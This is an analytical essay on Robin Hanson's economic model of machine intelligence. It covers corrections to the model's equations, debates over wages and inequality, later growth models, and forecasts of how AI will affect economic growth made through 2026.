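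The slip does not affect growth at the start or the end. When the border barely moves, both g_α × α and g_a are close to zero, and the equation reduces to the basic model's formula. Growth is then 4.3% when computers do about 7% of the jobs and 45% when they do nearly all of them. Hanson writes that gradual automation can widen the difference between these two rates, but the corrected equation gives some extra growth only during the transition.

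### Software, education and new jobs

The last model in the paper divides the inputs to each job further. People combine their labor with education, and machines combine hardware with software. Only hardware gets cheaper quickly, but the cost of software doesn't protect wages, because Hanson assumes that software matters as much to a machine at a given job as education does to a person. The two costs cancel when an employer compares a person with a machine, and the wage at the border again depends on the price of hardware. When a machine takes over a job, software replaces education in production, so the other shares don't change and steady growth is as fast as before. If machines needed much more software than people need education, falling hardware prices would affect less of production, so growth would be slower and wages would fall more slowly.

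This part of the paper also contains slips, though none changes the conclusion. Hanson describes σ as the importance of education and software, but the equation for a job's output attaches it to labor and hardware. A later equation has a² where it should have a, and the growth equation again contains a term in the human advantage that does not belong.

In the closing discussion, Hanson argues that the paper probably underestimates the effects of machine intelligence, because it mostly keeps technology exogenous and assumes strong diminishing returns, whereas growth theorists often assume constant or increasing returns. The paper leaves out changes in fertility and ignores uncertainty, so investors never ask for a higher return to cover risk.

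The model also leaves out new kinds of jobs. In the job continuum, new jobs would raise wages if people had a large enough advantage at them, because workers would have other work to do as machines took over the old jobs. Trammell and Korinek note that new occupations, such as web developer and data scientist, have partly made up for the jobs that automation removed. But human abilities are finite, and once machines have all of them, machines can do the new jobs too.

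## How the model's assumptions have fared, 2009 to 2026

In 2009 the software executive Martin Ford argued in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* that fast growth and collapsing wages can't go together. Wages pay for most of what people consume, he wrote, so if wages collapse, sales collapse too. Investment could not fill the gap, because firms invest in order to sell to consumers later. He also doubted that owners would get rich, since a share is worth only what investors expect the firm to earn. Share prices would have to rise because owners were spending more, but that spending would itself depend on the rise in share prices.

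Hanson replied in *Take Both Econ Tech Seriously*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that extreme inequality might be unjust and politically dangerous but would not shrink the economy. Any share of income that labor loses goes to the owners of capital, and producers can make what rich people want. He suggested ignoring share prices and imagining firms that rent machines from their owners, at a rent equal to the machines' marginal product.

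Ford (2009), in *Why I think Robin Hanson is wrong*, turned to the transition, using Hanson's example of machines going from 25% to 75% of jobs in four years. In Ford's scenario, unemployment passes 15% and then 20%, people who expect to lose their jobs hoard money and stop paying their mortgages, and consumption and investment fall together. Ford argued that software that could do routine jobs would be enough to cause this, even without true machine intelligence. Hanson answered that a sudden change would be disruptive but need not reduce production. Ford pointed to the recession of the time, in which production had fallen.

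Hanson has the better argument about the long run. Once growth is steady, owners' consumption grows as fast as output, so firms have future customers to invest for. But the model can't show that an economy would get through the change without a slump, because it assumes that consumption and investment always add up to output, and it leaves out money, debt and unemployment. Trammell and Korinek also assume that every worker has a job, but warn that this may be a poor assumption if wages fall a lot.

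### Rich people, poor machines

In 2010 Hanson discussed the long run with Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, and they nearly agreed. Hanson summarized that the few future humans who are not robots might live well on average, while most creatures descended from us would consume little more than they need to survive. Caplan gave his "translation" of this in *What the Future Holds*, on Bet On It. In his version, wages fall to subsistence for everyone, but humans also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while robots have only their wages. His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." Simon is presumably Julian Simon, an economist who thought growing populations make people richer, rather than Herbert Simon.

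Caplan and Hanson differed mainly over whether to count the machines when judging how well off the population is, which a growth model can't settle. Caplan wrote that if robots have no mental states, their low wages hurt nobody, any more than his toaster suffers from having no bread to eat. Hanson's summary treats the machines as our descendants, and counting them makes most of the population poor.

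In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, and proposed a kind of insurance. It splits a share in a global index fund into two claims. The first becomes the whole share if machines suddenly take most jobs before a set date, and the second does if they don't. If the share costs $100 and investors think the event has a 5% chance, the first claim should cost roughly $5 and the second $95. Workers would buy the first claim and investors the second. No insurance company would have to find the money for a payout, because the fund already holds the assets. The prices would also give a running forecast of when machines might take most jobs.

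Hanson put the cost of insuring a job that pays $30,000 a year against a 1% yearly risk of losing it at about $300 a year. At fair odds, $300 buys a payout of only $30,000, which replaces one year's pay when the loss is permanent. To replace the wage permanently at a 5% return, a worker would need $600,000 of assets, and the premium would be $6,000 a year. If returns rose to 50%, as they might in the model's fast phase, the worker would need $60,000, and the premium would be $600 a year.

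The trigger Hanson gives as an example, a fall in labor force participation from above 35% to below 10% within ten years, is also a problem. The labor force includes people who are looking for work, so even mass unemployment might not trigger a payout. Falling wages might not either, since Hanson's paper allows for people who keep working for fulfillment when their wages are negligible. A trigger based on wages would fit the model better.

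### Why wages fall in some models and not in others

People would need less insurance if wages held up, and in some later models they do. Trammell and Korinek rebuilt Hanson's model in a simpler form, with a fixed supply of land as the reason for diminishing returns. With Hanson's symbols for the product shares, output is

Y = Q^β × L^α × W^(1 − α − β)

where Q is equipment, L is human and robot labor, and W is land. Firms can use capital either as equipment or as robot workers. The version has no computer price P. Instead, technology raises the amount of useful equipment, or the number of robots, that a unit of capital provides. If α is 0.25, β is 0.5, the human population is constant and this technology improves by 10% a year, the growth rates are as follows.

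| | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Before robots are worth using | 10% | 10% |
| With robots, if technology improves robots and equipment | 30% | −10% |
| With robots, if technology improves equipment only | 20% | 0% |

In the second row a robot costs less output every year, and in the third its cost stays constant, so the table is consistent with Hanson's wage rule. But the split between robots and equipment comes from Trammell and Korinek's simplification. In Hanson's own equations, wages fall if P falls and the interest rate is constant, even if ordinary capital doesn't get cheaper.

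Restrepo also ties wages to the value of the computing that could replace a worker, but reaches a better result for workers. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work such as hospitality or crafts, which people may keep. If all work is bottleneck work, computers end up doing some of every task, and output becomes a sum:

Y = v × (computing power + the computing needed to replace all human work)

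Here v is the output from one unit of computing. If replacing a worker takes 10 units and each unit produces $5,000 a year, the wage is $50,000. Adding computers doesn't change the wage, because each added computer produces as much as the last, so labor's share of a growing economy goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10^54. All living human brains together would perform at most about 10^28.

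Restrepo also shows that total wages end up at least as high as before artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced what they used to. In a competitive economy, resources are already where they produce the most, so the move can't raise total output. The workers must have been adding at least that much to output outside the zone, and earning at least that much in wages. Individual workers can still lose, because if better software suddenly automates the last task that a group of workers had to themselves, their wage drops at once. Hanson's model can't show this, because all its workers are interchangeable.

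The zone argument assumes that people and computing are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo says it fails if production also needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete for them. This is the first assumption that separates his result from Hanson's. Trammell explains why it matters in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. If people and equivalent machines are counted as one workforce, and output is proportional to its size, one more worker always adds the same amount. If output is instead proportional to the square root of its size, a workforce a hundred times as large cuts what one more worker adds to a tenth. Trammell thinks the first case, constant returns, is a reasonable approximation near present conditions, since natural resources earn a small share of income. But an economy that grows 90-fold in a decade would soon leave those conditions.

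The second assumption concerns ordinary capital. Even with constant returns, Hanson's equations would have wages falling. Suppose factories and other ordinary capital keep their share of 0.5, and labor and computers have the other 0.5. As computers get cheaper, the interest rate rises without limit and ordinary capital becomes ever more expensive to use. Wage growth approaches

g_A + β × g_P = 1% − 0.5 × 34.7%

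or a fall of about 16% a year instead of 35%. Machine workers get cheaper and factories don't, so each worker has less and less factory to work with. Trammell reaches the same conclusion in general terms: wages can fall under constant returns if technology improves the machines that replace people faster than the equipment that helps them. Restrepo's model has no equipment apart from computing, so it rules this out.

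In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that constant returns would hold, because computing can't easily replace materials such as rare earth minerals. They also object that the good news for workers comes from a comparison with an economy that has no automation, so it doesn't show that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

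### The projection for 2025

Hanson had defended 45% growth with a projection whose median was a switch around 2025 to world output doubling every one to two years. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) sets out the method. It describes world output over two million years as a sequence of growth modes. In the version Hanson preferred, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would double every 6.3 years once industry fully took over. He then assumed that the next change would resemble the earlier ones in how much output grows beforehand and how much growth speeds up.

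The forecast depends heavily on which earlier change the next one resembles, because there are so few to go by. The revised paper no longer gives 2025, and its sample dates run from 1963 to 2162. In its preferred version, the next doubling time is about two weeks.

World output in the mid-2020s was growing by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. The switch did not come by the median date, but a median leaves a 50% chance that it comes later. The preferred version also overestimated ordinary growth, since its formula implies about 5.5% a year by 2020. Hanson had some warning that this version could predict growth poorly, because when he fitted it only to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the next century, and output actually grew 37-fold.

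The working paper mentioned a second forecast, that cheap computers would have as much raw power as a human brain by 2025. This forecast was much more accurate, if Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 estimate of about $15,000 for such a machine is right. Hardware prices are therefore probably not what has kept growth at its old rate.

The effects of AI on the economy are easiest to see in American investment. Estevao (2026) writes in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* that AI accounts for a large share of the country's growth, through demand for servers, data centers, software and power. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, though he wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*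 warns against reading too much into such figures. In a survey of 6,000 executives that Princeton (2026) summarizes, AI had little effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to double productivity growth over the next three, which would still leave growth far below 45%.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes the delay to "weak links," tasks that limit what the others can achieve. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. Jones thinks growth may well accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

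Hanson's basic model allows for some of this. With a product share of 0.02, a 100-million-fold increase in computers raises output by only about 45%, before any reinvestment. The disagreement is about what happens as machines take over more jobs. Suppose machines raise the output of half of all jobs a hundredfold and leave the other half unchanged. In Hanson's job formula, which has an elasticity of substitution between jobs of one, the economy's combined work rises tenfold and can keep rising as the machines improve. If the elasticity is one half, meaning jobs are harder to substitute for one another, combined work nearly doubles and can't rise past double however much the machines improve.

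Trammell and Korinek report that studies of labor and capital as a whole usually find an elasticity well below one. That favors Jones as long as some essential jobs need people, but it matters much less once machines can do everything.

One such job might be building the robots. Hanson assumes that the economy can turn its output into machine workers as easily as into factories. Trammell and Korinek describe a 2017 model by Mookherjee and Ray in which making robots also takes labor. In that model, growth continues without technical progress only if a robot making other robots can, given enough capital, produce more robot labor than it uses up. Otherwise human labor remains scarce, output reaches a ceiling and labor's share of income approaches 100%, the opposite of Hanson's result.

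### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasts still differ widely. The lowest that Princeton lists, from Daron Acemoglu, is that AI will add a total of 0.5% to output over a decade. In September 2026 the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas examined the highest forecasts. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, which reproduces the opening of their essay, lists predictions of 10–15% annual growth from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic; 30% or more from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner; and yearly doublings in the 2030s from an Anthropic researcher. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline.

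Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, model three possible paths to 2030. AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches about 15% a year by 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that in this scenario AI does nearly a third of the economy's work and unemployment is close to 12%. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves.

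Labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45% in the extreme scenario, but output is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. The same can happen in Hanson's job continuum while people still do most jobs. The scenario ends long before the stage at which wages collapse in his model.

People in cognitive occupations suffer large losses that the total does not show. Compensating them would cost about 9% of GDP, which Korinek and colleagues call unprecedented. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, finds this too pessimistic because many accountants will retire over ten years, young people will choose other work, and American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, when the economy was shrinking. Ford's old objection applies to this model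 too. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, without accounting for whether anyone can afford to buy it.

### Falling AI costs and the price P

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. Hanson assumes that P, the price of a unit of hardware, halves every two years. If P fell 13-fold a year instead, his formula would give growth of about 305% a year, with output doubling in under three months. But Epoch AI's figure includes better software as well as cheaper hardware, so it can't be substituted directly for the fall in P. It also measures the cost of passing a fixed test, and a system that answers science questions for almost nothing may still be unable to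 run a laboratory.

The fall in hardware prices alone has been much less dramatic. Thompson and colleagues show that the price of a given amount of microprocessor performance fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Progress in graphics chips, which AI mostly uses, stayed fast for longer. If P fell by 8% a year, Hanson's formula would give growth of about 14% with machine workers.

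Software has improved much faster than hardware. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Hanson's last model assumed instead that hardware gets cheaper quickly and software does not. He did mention that the model could include cheaper software by letting the human advantage at each job, a(θ), shrink over time. Epoch AI's estimate fits better in a(θ) than in P. If the advantage shrank equally at every job, wages would suffer just as they would from a faster fall in P. If it shrank only at jobs that resemble test questions, machines would take those jobs sooner, and people would keep their advantage in the rest.
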